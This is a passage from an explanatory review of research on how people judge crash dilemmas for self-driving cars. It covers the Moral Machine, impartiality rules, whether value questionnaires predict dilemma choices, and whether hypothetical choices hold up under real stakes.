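Most people still favored equality on gender, age, fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but on lawfulness 53.1% wanted to spare people who obey the law. The objection is therefore partly right, because the wording mattered, but it cannot account for most of the support for equality. The wording may not account for the whole drop either, because the samples also differed. The first was designed to resemble two national populations, while the second was a convenience sample of people, averaging 35 years old, from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To isolate the effect of the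 wording, the researchers would have had to randomly assign people from one sample to the two versions.

It is also unclear what treating the two groups equally would mean in the numbers question. Someone who believes that every life counts the same has a reason to save the larger group. Others may take equal treatment to mean giving each group the same chance of survival. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that a random draw would kill the larger group about half the time, although only 0.3% of participants said they wanted to save fewer people. Some of the 39.7% who chose equality probably did not consider that consequence.

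Awad and colleagues also argue that the Moral Machine never prevented anyone from being impartial. Every scene differed in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could decide by something else, such as whether the car would swerve. If millions of people had done this, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list instead of third. This argument is correct but incomplete, because such a visitor would have needed some other rule for deciding, and the site didn't provide one.

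### Impartiality needs a second rule

If a car must hit either a man or a woman, an instruction to ignore gender doesn't determine which one it should hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) build on this point in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They use the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a choice is impartial when a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. Impartiality in this sense excludes some reasons for a decision without providing others.

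Several rules could settle a choice without favoring either gender. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. A random draw could decide which of them it hits. Under a rule of inaction, the car would stay on course and kill the woman. Under a rule of alternation, it would kill the woman if the last such crash had killed a man. All three rules are impartial about gender, but only the random draw gives the two people equal chances in this crash. The term "equality option" hides these differences, which is why Paulo and colleagues prefer the term "impartiality".

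The rules sometimes have to be combined. In another of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and staying on course would kill both. Saving as many lives as possible requires swerving but doesn't settle the direction, while choosing at random among all three paths could kill both. Combining the two rules, by choosing at random between left and right, saves one of them without considering age.

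To find out which rules people accept, Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people how to program cars for three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different third option each time (inaction, random choice or alternation), so everyone answered nine questions. Every option stated plainly that someone would die, which addressed the earlier objection about wording.

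Participants chose the impartial answer in 89.5% of gender cases, 73.5% of status cases and 41.2% of age cases. They saved the child in the remaining age cases. Inaction was the most popular impartial rule at 76.1%, followed by random choice at 67.0% and alternation at 61.1%. Someone who cared only about impartiality would have accepted any impartial rule, so the 15-point difference between inaction and alternation shows that some people cared which rule they were offered.

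With so few participants, the age figure could easily be off by several points, perhaps as many as ten, but it is still well below the 77.3% and 61.1% in Bigman and Gray's studies. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer options. Bigman and Gray's participants could endorse equal treatment without deciding what it meant, whereas these participants had to accept a particular way of letting children die. If they are right, some of the support for ignoring age depends on leaving the procedure unspecified.

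People may also like inaction for reasons unrelated to impartiality. Paulo and colleagues suggest that it appeals because it involves no deliberate decision to kill. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes research by Meder and colleagues, who found that people generally preferred a car to stay in its lane and thought this morally acceptable even when it didn't minimise the expected harm. Staying in lane is also an easy rule for a machine to follow, because it requires no information about the people on the other path.

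The popularity of inaction is hard to reconcile with the Moral Machine results. Age, gender and status made up half of the designed scenes. If 76% of visitors had followed the inaction rule in those scenes, and the car's path had made no difference otherwise, the AMCE for staying would have been about 0.38. The actual figure was 0.06. The two samples differ and the calculation is rough, but the gap is very large. It suggests that many people accept "stay in the lane" when it is offered as a rule but do not think to apply it when they see pictures of the victims. Visitors could have chosen impartially in the way Awad and colleagues describe, but few seem to have done so.

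### Leaving it to chance

Paulo and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara measured moral outrage at cars that kill. Participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, such as the old or the young, even when they didn't favour that group. A car that chose its victims at random provoked less outrage. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness to a forced choice. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead that participants accepted randomness only because it was the one impartial option in the study. The finding that people prefer inaction to random choice supports this view.

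Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, made the test harder by having people choose between leaving the outcome to chance and saving more people. Students in a German laboratory earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one other participant or two others would lose their earnings, or let the computer choose at random. Of the 52 students who knew that nobody would really lose anything, 18 (34.6%) left it to the computer, compared with 23 (46%) of the 50 whose decisions took effect. This difference is too small to show that real money made students more likely to leave the choice to chance.

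Choosing at random raises the expected number of people who lose their money from one to 1.5, because two people lose it half the time. The students who chose it can't have been trying to avoid finding out who lost, because the instructions said they would learn the result. They also weren't obviously avoiding a moral decision. When 72 other students divided 100 points among the possible decisions according to how moral they considered each one, random choice received an average of 45.1 points and taking one person's money received 43.6.

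In a follow-up survey in the United States, 30.6% of 389 people wanted a self-driving car to choose at random between killing one pedestrian and killing two, while 67.6% wanted it to kill the one. Another 372 people considered two Covid-19 patients who needed the same specialist: a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of this group, 51.1% favoured a random draw. People seem more willing to leave a decision to chance when neither outcome is plainly better, although the second scenario also differed in its setting and in its use of personal details.

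Answers also depend on whether researchers ask what people want or what they think is right. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, slightly more respondents preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents judged random decisions the most just. Anyone who treats direct statements as the true measure of public opinion has to choose between these answers. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers random choice for a more practical reason. Many people approve of cars that minimise deaths but don't want to buy one that is certain to sacrifice them, and a random draw would give passengers some chance of being spared.

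### A policy and a tie-breaker

People's choices and statements may differ because they hold two views: a general policy, such as that cars should ignore gender, and a tie-breaker for when they have to choose, such as that women should live if one sex has to die. Someone who holds both would look biased in a forced choice and egalitarian in a survey without having changed their mind.

Bigman and Gray's main study partly tests whether the same people would choose equality when they could and favor one group when they couldn't. Each participant was randomly assigned to one version of the questions, so the two groups should hold much the same views. In the forced version, 12.3% did not save women. In the version that offered equality, 2.1% did not choose it. Even if nobody would have done both, that leaves at least 85.6% who would choose equality when it was offered and save women when it wasn't.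 The same calculation gives at least 73.4% for equality and saving children, but only 39.3% for equality and saving the larger group. If the second sample resembled the first, the less flattering wording it was shown would reduce these minimums to about 80%, 57% and 18%.

So for gender, most people would favour women when forced to choose and choose equality when it is offered. The forced answers can't be mere guesses, because guesses would split about evenly. But they are a poor guide to policy, since almost nobody who could choose equality asked for cars that favour women. The same probably holds for fitness and status, where large majorities chose equality under the second wording. The status slider supports this, because Moral Machine visitors used it to reject a preference that their own choices had shown.

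Awad and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people have no settled view and each method reveals a different part of their inconsistent preferences. They also warn that people asked directly may give answers that sound good. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, found some evidence of social influence on a related question, whether people object to AI making such decisions at all. Their participants rated decisions in which a driver had already crashed into one group of people to save another, and the ratings were no lower when the driver was an AI than when it was human. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether such decisions were acceptable, people were less accepting of AI.

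To explain the difference, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko varied the direct question. Some people gave their opinion, some were told to set aside what the rest of society thinks before giving theirs, and some estimated society's opinion. The comparison showed that people who simply gave their opinion gave some weight to what others think. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that ratings of cases are the better measure of individual preferences. That may be right for private attitudes, but a rule for every car on the road affects everybody, so a person might sensibly consider other people's views when recommending one. Their direct answer could then be a sincere opinion about policy and still poorly predict what they would click on.

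The tie-breaker account also fits poorly with the Moral Machine's design. Someone whose policy was to ignore personal features and stay in the lane would have had no ties to break, because every scene offered a choice between staying and swerving. Yet age had about eight times the effect of the car's path. Either most visitors arrived without such a policy, or they chose the victims they would rather save and set aside their views on how cars should be programmed.

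The account hardly applies to the number of lives. Majorities wanted cars to save more people whether or not they had an equality option, and slider settings also favoured the larger group. The result for lawfulness was closer, with a slim majority for sparing the law-abiding under the second wording. Results differ most between the methods on age. Support for ignoring age was 77.3% when the wording vaguely promised equal treatment, 61.1% when it mentioned killing and 41.2% when people had to accept a specific rule. Moral Machine users, by contrast, mostly set their sliders in favour of the young. Many people therefore seem to support protecting children as a policy, though how many depends on what ignoring age would require.

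## Whether general value questionnaires predict dilemma choices

Moral Machine visitors used sliders to judge the same nine factors they had just seen in the crash scenes. A general value survey is a harder test of whether stated values predict choices, because people rating equality or tradition aren't thinking about car crashes. If their ratings still predicted whom they would spare, researchers could use existing surveys to learn a good deal about public opinion on machines. The evidence is fairly encouraging for whole countries but much weaker for individuals.

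### Comparing countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 Moral Machine respondents. They then grouped the countries with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and found three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

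The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed on sparing pedestrians or people who cross legally. Language doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since the same clusters appeared among visitors who relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions.

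The position of a country with few respondents is uncertain in this scheme. If 101 people each played one session, they would supply about 200 age scenes, and chance alone could easily move their country's age effect by 0.12 in either direction. But the clusters overall broadly match the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists draw from answers to the World Values Survey.

Awad and colleagues also made a more direct comparison with the World Values Survey. For 72 countries, they measured how far the nine Moral Machine preferences were from those of the United States, and compared this with a measure of how far each country's survey answers were from American ones. The two distances had a correlation of 0.49. Countries whose people answer the survey more like Americans also tend to make Moral Machine choices more like Americans do, though there are many exceptions.

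This correlation is the best-known evidence that value surveys and dilemma choices agree, but it doesn't link any particular value to any particular choice. Two countries can be equally far from the United States even if people in one care far more about youth than Americans do and people in the other care far less. And since much of the survey has little to do with morality, a country could be far from the United States mainly because of its answers to questions that have no bearing on a crash.

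The other country-level results do concern particular preferences.

| Measure of the country | Moral Machine preference | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 87 | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 87 | 0.43 |
| Income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 98 | 0.41 |
| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 110 | 0.34 |
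| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 122 | 0.30 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 104 | 0.29 |

Individualism is the only measure in the table that describes a country's values. Awad and colleagues suggest that collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, are less willing to sacrifice the old to save the young. The remaining rows describe the conditions people live in. Where institutions are weak, for example, people may be used to seeing others break rules without punishment, and so judge jaywalkers less harshly. The researchers leave open whether living with economic inequality shapes people's moral preferences or whether egalitarian norms reduce both inequality and the bias towards executives.

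Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the data are sound, even though the visitors chose to take part. That seems fair, because if people had clicked at random or only for fun, the preference for sparing executives would probably not have risen with a country's income inequality. This supports the quality of the data, but it doesn't show that values explain the choices.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

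The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, known as the switch, the loop and the footbridge. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 people had completed all three. In the loop, a man can divert the trolley onto a side track, where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. As in the footbridge case, one person's death is the means of saving the five, but nobody has to push anyone.

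On average, 81% of a country's respondents chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied widely between countries, especially in Asia. The researchers note that earlier comparisons of the United States with China or Japan probably exaggerated the East-West difference, because Americans are among the Westerners most willing to make the sacrifice, while Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in the East.

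Among the country measures, the team was most interested in relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. It correlated with choosing the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 23 countries; the first could plausibly be anything from 0.36 to 0.85. The association remained when the team controlled for individualism, income and religiosity.

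The proposed explanation is based on the risk of losing friends and has little to do with what people value. Other research has found that people trust someone less if they endorse the sacrifice. Where friendships last for life and are hard to replace, it is risky to hold an opinion that puts friends off, so fewer people express it and perhaps fewer come to hold it. If so, two people with identical value ratings could answer the footbridge case differently because losing friends would hurt one of them more. This is still a conjecture, partly because the research on trust comes from Western countries.

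### Why country averages say little about individuals

The 0.50 for individualism can't show that individualists prefer to save the larger group. Suppose three countries have two citizens each, and every citizen has a score for individualism and a score for how strongly they favour the larger group.

| Country | First citizen (individualism, larger group) | Second citizen (individualism, larger group) | Average |
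|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Y | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Z | 6, 10 | 8, 8 | 7, 9 |

The country averages for individualism and for preferring to save the larger group rise together, with a correlation of 1, but within every country the more individualist citizen cares less about saving the larger group. Using the national averages to predict which of two people from the same country would save more lives would therefore give the wrong answer every time. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

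The example is extreme, but a milder version of the problem is almost unavoidable. The correlation across all individuals combines a part that comes from differences between countries and a part that comes from differences within them:

r(all individuals) = r(between) × √(B₁B₂) + r(within) × √((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variation in values and in choices that lie between countries. If countries account for a tenth of the variation in each, a between-country correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the correlation across individuals. The rest depends on the correlation within countries, which can't be calculated from national averages.

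Careless clicks and unusual opinions also tend to cancel out in a national average, so correlations should be higher across countries than across individuals, even when the same process is at work in both.

The Moral Machine's data also suggest, indirectly, that general values have little effect on dilemma choices. Awad and colleagues analyzed the 492,921 people who had reported all six of their background characteristics, including politics and religion, and found no effect as large as 0.1 on any of the nine preferences. Political and religious views correlate with the values that questionnaires measure, so if those values had a large effect on these choices, politics and religion would probably have more than a small effect.

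### Predicting one person's answers

No published study appears to have tested whether Schwartz's ten values predict choices in vehicle dilemmas. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), a paper about how machines should reason morally, assumes that different value priorities will lead to different decisions when a self-driving car faces a dilemma. This assumption is plausible but needs testing.

The closest test involving vehicles measured personality instead of values. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) examined whether two personality inventories, along with age, gender, education and whether the person drove, could predict answers to a self-driving car dilemma. They could not. More surprisingly, answers to the trolley problem weren't significantly associated with answers to the car dilemma either, though people who found the first trolley question hard also tended to find the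 car dilemma hard. These null results don't exclude small effects, but if one dilemma barely predicts another, there is little reason to expect a general questionnaire to predict much.

Value questionnaires have predicted more in studies of trolley-type cases. Among 307 people who completed a moral foundations questionnaire and judged a set of sacrificial dilemmas, those who put more weight on harm or purity were less willing to accept killing one person to save several, and those who put more weight on loyalty to their group were more willing. Harm and purity explained similar amounts of the variation. This counts against the theory that moral judgement always comes down to perceived harm, which implies that harm should be by far the best predictor in dilemmas about killing. It also shows that the relevant value isn't always the obvious one, since nothing in a trolley case is impure in the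 ordinary sense.

In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) used a questionnaire much closer in content to the dilemmas. Seventy-one students rated their agreement with principles such as "One should never psychologically or physically harm another person". They also answered 14 dilemmas, including one about smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group hiding in a cellar. The more strongly students agreed with the principles, the less often they favoured the sacrifice (correlation of −0.32).

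Squaring the correlation shows that agreement with the principles accounts for about 10% of the variation in willingness to sacrifice. If scores are bell-shaped, a student in the half of the sample that agreed more with the principles would also be in the half that was less willing to sacrifice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.5. How much students said they relied on deliberation rather than intuition predicted their answers at least as well, with a correlation of 0.39.

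The closest study using Schwartz's values is *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (Bacchini, De Angelis and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 755 Italian teenagers whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable in the switch and footbridge cases, and measured universalism with three of the short portraits. Universalism had no significant effect in the switch case. In the footbridge case, each extra point on the six-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting the push by about 0.77. Starting from 28%, the share of the whole sample who accepted it, one more point would lower a teenager's chance of accepting to about 23%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the real effect could be close to zero.

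These results are in line with research on everyday behaviour. Van den Berg and colleagues reviewed studies that related general moral values to specific acts and found that even the significant correlations were no higher than about 0.2 to 0.3, which means that values accounted for at most 4–9% of the variation in behaviour. They suspect that the typical correlation is lower still, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no relationship. In their own Dutch surveys, general moral values were poor predictors of voluntary work, unpaid care, compliance with Covid-19 rules and eating meat. All of this behaviour was self-reported and none of it involved a dilemma, so these findings are only a rough guide to how well values should predict dilemma choices.

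### Rules that cost nothing to endorse

The link is weak partly because respondents give up nothing when they rate a value highly or declare a rule absolute. Two further experiments by Bartels show how much this matters.

Forty-eight students read a list of acts, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and marked each one as unobjectionable, acceptable for a large enough benefit, or "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". The last answer indicates what psychologists call a protected value. The students then read about officials who had to decide whether to cause some harm to prevent greater harm. In one case, 600 children would die of an epidemic without a vaccine, but the vaccine would kill 480. One official refused to vaccinate because she did not want to kill any children, and another vaccinated after working out the numbers.

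When students judged one decision at a time, they rated harmful but beneficial actions lower in areas where they had a protected value (an average of 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 8) than in areas where they had none (5.39). About two months later, 32 of the students rated both officials' decisions side by side. This time they clearly preferred the action that saved more, and having a protected value made no reliable difference to that preference. If anything, students with a protected value disapproved more of the official who did nothing.

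Some of the people who had said that no benefit could justify a harm therefore approved of that harm when they saw it next to the alternative. They may still have been sincere. Someone may think the extinction of a species is so terrible that no benefit could excuse it, and for the same reason prefer losing 16 species to losing 20. They couldn't express that preference on the questionnaire, because its items mentioned the harm and an unspecified benefit but never a greater loss of the same kind.

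The change also fits what researchers know about consumer choices. Bartels describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for ice cream. Those who saw only a 7-ounce serving overflowing a small cup offered more than those who saw only an 8-ounce serving in a cup that was too big, but people who saw both offered more for the larger serving. It is hard to judge 7 or 8 ounces on its own, but easy to see whether a cup is full, so people rely mostly on fullness until they can compare the amounts.

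A value survey resembles the first condition and a dilemma the second. When people rate "caring for people who have suffered" in a survey, they see only that idea. A Moral Machine scene shows both groups of victims, and the difference in their numbers is the easiest thing to see. People would probably give numbers more weight in the dilemma even if their values stayed the same.

Bartels studied few students, and they rated the officials' decisions rather than making their own choices. The two experiments were also two months apart, and a third of the students didn't return for the second, although their earlier answers were similar to those of the students who did. A direct test would have randomly assigned people to see one decision or both.

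### One value, opposite choices

Two people can also share a value and disagree about what it requires. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of someone driving their mother to hospital in an emergency. Care for others may lead one driver to speed and another to keep to the limit to avoid endangering others. Both drivers would get the same high score for care on a questionnaire.

Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, tested this idea with 1,724 online participants. They first measured people's values with 57 of Schwartz's portraits, then randomly varied the description of a choice. In one story, participants could hire an immigrant for an IT job. One group read that the man had suffered discrimination, another that he had been accused of sexual harassment, and a third read neither.

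| How the story described the applicant | Change in attitude towards hiring him for each extra point of universalism |
|---|---|
| Had suffered discrimination | +0.46 |
| No extra information | +0.30 |
| Accused of sexual harassment | −0.32 |

Participants rated their attitudes towards hiring the man on a seven-point scale. People who scored higher on universalism, which includes concern for justice and equality, were more favourable in the first two groups and less favourable in the third. If a researcher had combined equal numbers from the first and third groups without knowing what each had read, the two slopes would have averaged only 0.07, and universalism would have looked almost irrelevant even though it affected answers considerably in both groups.

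The researchers repeated the experiment for security, using a story about a shared car ride, and for conformity, using a story about a training course. In every case, people who held the value more strongly favoured the option more when the story presented it as serving that value, and less when the story presented it as a threat to that value. The effects were weaker for conformity, with slopes of +0.16 and −0.08.

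This is good evidence that whether a value leads someone to support or oppose an act depends on what they think the act would mean for that value. It is less clear how often people disagree about the same act, because different groups in the experiment received different facts. An accusation of harassment is new information about the applicant, and anyone who values justice has reason to respond to it.

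In crash dilemmas, though, people who share a value seem likely to disagree about what it implies, since a belief in equality can support either ignoring age or saving the child. Bacchini and colleagues expected universalism to make teenagers less willing to sacrifice someone, on the grounds that it stresses preserving human life. But equal concern for all six people on the tracks could just as well favour saving the five. If some teenagers reasoned one way and some the other, the effects would partly cancel out, which might be why universalism made no detectable difference in the switch case.

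More specific questions reduce this ambiguity. When Van den Berg and colleagues tried to predict how much meat people ate, questions about the treatment of animals did somewhat better than questions about morality in general. Someone who objects to harming animals has already worked out much of what that value implies for eating meat. The same reasoning suggests that asking whether young people should have priority for a scarce treatment would predict choices between younger and older people better than asking how much someone values equality. But the more closely a questionnaire resembles the dilemma, the less it shows about how well general values predict choices.

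### Principles in the abstract and in detail

People may judge a detailed case differently from a bare description, even when it is clear what a principle forbids. Bartels tested this by adding a few words to some of the 14 dilemmas. In the cellar case, the longer version described the baby writhing and desperately struggling to breathe, but the number of lives at stake stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (refuse the sacrifice) to 1 (make it), the average answer was 0.45 for the standard versions and 0.37 for the vivid ones. Raising the number of people at risk from six to twenty increased the average to 0.54.

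These students' questionnaire scores stayed the same across versions of the dilemma, so their agreement with moral rules cannot explain why their answers changed. A questionnaire can at best predict who will be more reluctant than average, because the number of people who refuse depends on how the researcher presents the dilemma.

People can also accept a rule and still set it aside. Bartels reports that in an earlier experiment by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, participants considered pushing a man to his death to stop a virus that would kill billions. Although 68% said the push would break a moral rule, only 24% thought it would be wrong all things considered. A questionnaire about rules would have recorded the first judgement, but dilemma choices depend on the second.

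People's answers also depend on their state of mind. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* found that how abstractly people were thinking affected their answers to the footbridge problem. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) found across seven studies that choices shifted with whose perspective people took and whether they decided intuitively or after deliberation. The evidence on perspective is mixed, however. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* compared people who imagined sitting in the car with people who imagined voting on how it should behave, and found no significant difference in how often they would let it kill a pedestrian.

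Moral Machine visitors could click as fast as they liked and identify with anyone in the picture, whereas people filling in a value questionnaire are usually reflecting on their life in general. If mood and perspective affect choices, as Frank and colleagues found, the same person would answer the two in different states of mind.

### Different things under similar names

Some comparisons fail because the questionnaire and the dilemma measure different things. Research with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale shows why people who choose to sacrifice one person to save five needn't score highly on a questionnaire about utilitarian values, even though psychologists long called that choice "utilitarian".

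According to Nintil's blog post *a breakthrough in moral psychology*, the scale's items on impartial beneficence and those on instrumental harm correlated at only 0.14 in the validation sample. Each set therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Kahane and colleagues instruct researchers to average each set separately.

Trolley cases concern only instrumental harm. One item on instrumental harm says that it is sometimes "morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage" if this saves more people overall. This is close to a trolley problem, so agreement with it ought to predict dilemma answers. There is less reason to expect this of the items about giving away money one doesn't need. In earlier work, Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of the sacrifice were no more willing than others, and sometimes less willing, to donate to people in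 poor countries or to reject favouritism towards their compatriots. A questionnaire that combined both sets of items under one label would therefore predict trolley answers poorly even if people's values and choices were consistent.

As Conway points out, choosing the sacrifice doesn't show that someone is a utilitarian. In the Italian study, teenagers with more callous and unemotional traits were more likely to accept pushing a person off the footbridge to save five others, and those traits don't suggest unusual concern for the people saved.

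Even attitudes to instrumental harm may have little influence on Moral Machine choices, because a car that swerves into one group to avoid another doesn't use anyone's death as a means. Several of the Moral Machine's nine factors also have no counterpart in a value survey. For example, it is hard to say which of Schwartz's ten values should make somebody spare an athlete rather than a large man, or a pedestrian rather than a passenger. A low correlation isn't evidence of inconsistency when no value clearly applies.

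### How much of the gap is measurement error

Part of the weakness is statistical. Any measurement contains some noise, and noise makes two things look less related than they are. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between people, with the rest due to chance. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

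Suppose people's values and their dispositions in dilemmas truly correlate at 0.5, the questionnaire has a good reliability of 0.8, and the dilemma measure has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28. A moderately strong relationship would then look like one of the modest results in the literature, and would appear to account for 8% of the variation instead of 25%.

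A reliability of 0.4 is not a pessimistic assumption for the two scenes about a factor in a single Moral Machine session. Two age scenes would have that reliability if people's answers to one correlated at 0.25 with their answers to the other. Ten scenes would raise the reliability to about 0.77 and the observed correlation in the example from 0.28 to 0.39. So researchers testing individual values against crash choices would do better to show each person many scenes about one factor than a few about each factor.

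Questionnaires can be unreliable too. The three universalism items that Bacchini and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.62. That alone would have reduced any correlation between universalism and the teenagers' dilemma answers by about a fifth, since √0.62 is 0.79. The dilemma answers must also have contained some error, because each teenager judged each case only once.

Noise doesn't explain everything, though. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.1, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.04, for example 0.2 each, which is too low for serious research. The formula can also err in the other direction. If some people want to appear kind in both the questionnaire and the dilemma, their errors are related, and the observed correlation may be too high.

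Random error also cannot produce the reversals in the hiring experiment, where the same value raised support for an applicant under one description and lowered it under another. More items and more scenes would bring the observed correlation closer to the true one. But if people who value equality to the same degree disagree about whether it favours the child, the true correlation between valuing equality and sparing children will be low.

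## Whether dilemma choices hold under real stakes and repeated asking

The weak link between questionnaires and dilemma choices would matter less if the choices were a good guide to behaviour, but Moral Machine choices are hypothetical too. A visitor's choice harms nobody, and the visitor gives up nothing. The same person might choose differently if the decision had real consequences, or if the same scene came up again a week later.

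Researchers can't stage a real trolley accident, so they have used substitutes such as electric shocks, children's meals, medical treatment and small sums of money. Their results conflict on whether real stakes make people more willing to sacrifice one to spare several. Results are more consistent on whether a person's imagined choices predict their real ones. They usually do so weakly, but better when the two situations are nearly the same.

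### Shocks for mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the switch case in a laboratory at Ghent University. Each student entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock, and the students were told this immediately afterwards.

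Of the 192 students who faced real mice in cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 66% of them said they would press it.

All the students had also rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten standard dilemmas. These ratings predicted who would press the button in the imagined version, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no connection). With real mice the odds ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily explain. Psychopathic traits didn't predict the real decision either, although students with more of these traits had approved more of sacrifices in the dilemmas. In the real version, though, students who had approved of sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable.

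Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. The journal later published four commentaries, and Bostyn and Roets replied to all four in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019).

Evans and Brandt raised the most damaging objection, which was that the study never tested whether the two odds ratios differed. When they ran that test, they found no significant difference, because the published statistics put the odds ratio with real mice plausibly anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes the 2.14 from the imagined version. Bostyn and Roets agree and say the study was much too small for this comparison. They still think the data suggest a weaker link with real behaviour, though not conclusively.

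The two versions also differed in timing. Students in the real version had rated the ten dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while those in the imagined version answered the mouse question right after rating them. Answers given in one sitting would probably match more closely even if real stakes made no difference.

Plunkett and Greene combined each student's ratings of acting and of not acting into one score, which came close to predicting the real decision. Bostyn and Roets objected that the combined score discards information and that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley cases were designed to show how the same mind responds to different situations, such as the switch and the footbridge, not to sort people into types. This is a fair defence of the research tradition, but it doesn't help anyone trying to predict what particular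 people will do from their answers to dilemmas.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical judgements on different grounds, arguing that few people will ever face a real trolley problem but everybody judges those who do. Their argument fits the Moral Machine fairly well, because its visitors judged what a car should do and would never have to steer it themselves.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubted that the students believed in the shocks. On a scale from 0% (certain that shocks would come) to 100% (certain that they wouldn't), the average answer was 55%, so a typical student thought the shocks were about as likely to be fake as real, though only 12 of 198 said they had been completely certain that the mice were safe. Most students still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical did not change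 the results. Dickinson, whose own experiment comes later in this section, describes the evidence from the mouse experiments as mixed, and that evidence includes a replication that Bostyn's group published in 2025.

### Meals and medical treatment

Colman and colleagues had already found the opposite result with people as the victims. In their experiment, children in a Ugandan orphanage could lose meals the researchers had allocated to them. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five. Both British and Chinese participants were less willing to do this when the meals were real.

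Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, put human lives at stake. They worked with Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, and estimated that €380 pays for the treatment of five patients, one of whom would otherwise die. Participants learned that €380 was set aside for five patients in one Indian state. If they redirected the money to another state, the researchers would triple it, treating 15 patients and saving three lives, but the one life in the first state would be lost. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and participants could pull a lever to send it towards a single figure instead.

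Some participants made purely hypothetical decisions, while for the others each decision had a one in ten chance of being carried out. The researchers carried out 23 decisions, which paid to treat 265 patients and saved about 53 lives.

Of the 626 participants, 593 finished both sessions, held a week apart. Bénabou and colleagues analysed 548 of them, mostly German students. They excluded the very fastest participants. They also excluded 41 people who would rather give €2 to another participant than €15 to a children's cancer charity, because the other tasks made sense only for people who thought the donation was better.

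When the lives were hypothetical, 21% refused to pull the lever, compared with 24% when they were real. About a quarter of the same people refused in the classic train-track version.

| Harm to the victims | Chose the sacrifice, imagined | Chose the sacrifice, real |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
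| Lost tuberculosis treatment, mostly German students | 79% | 76% |

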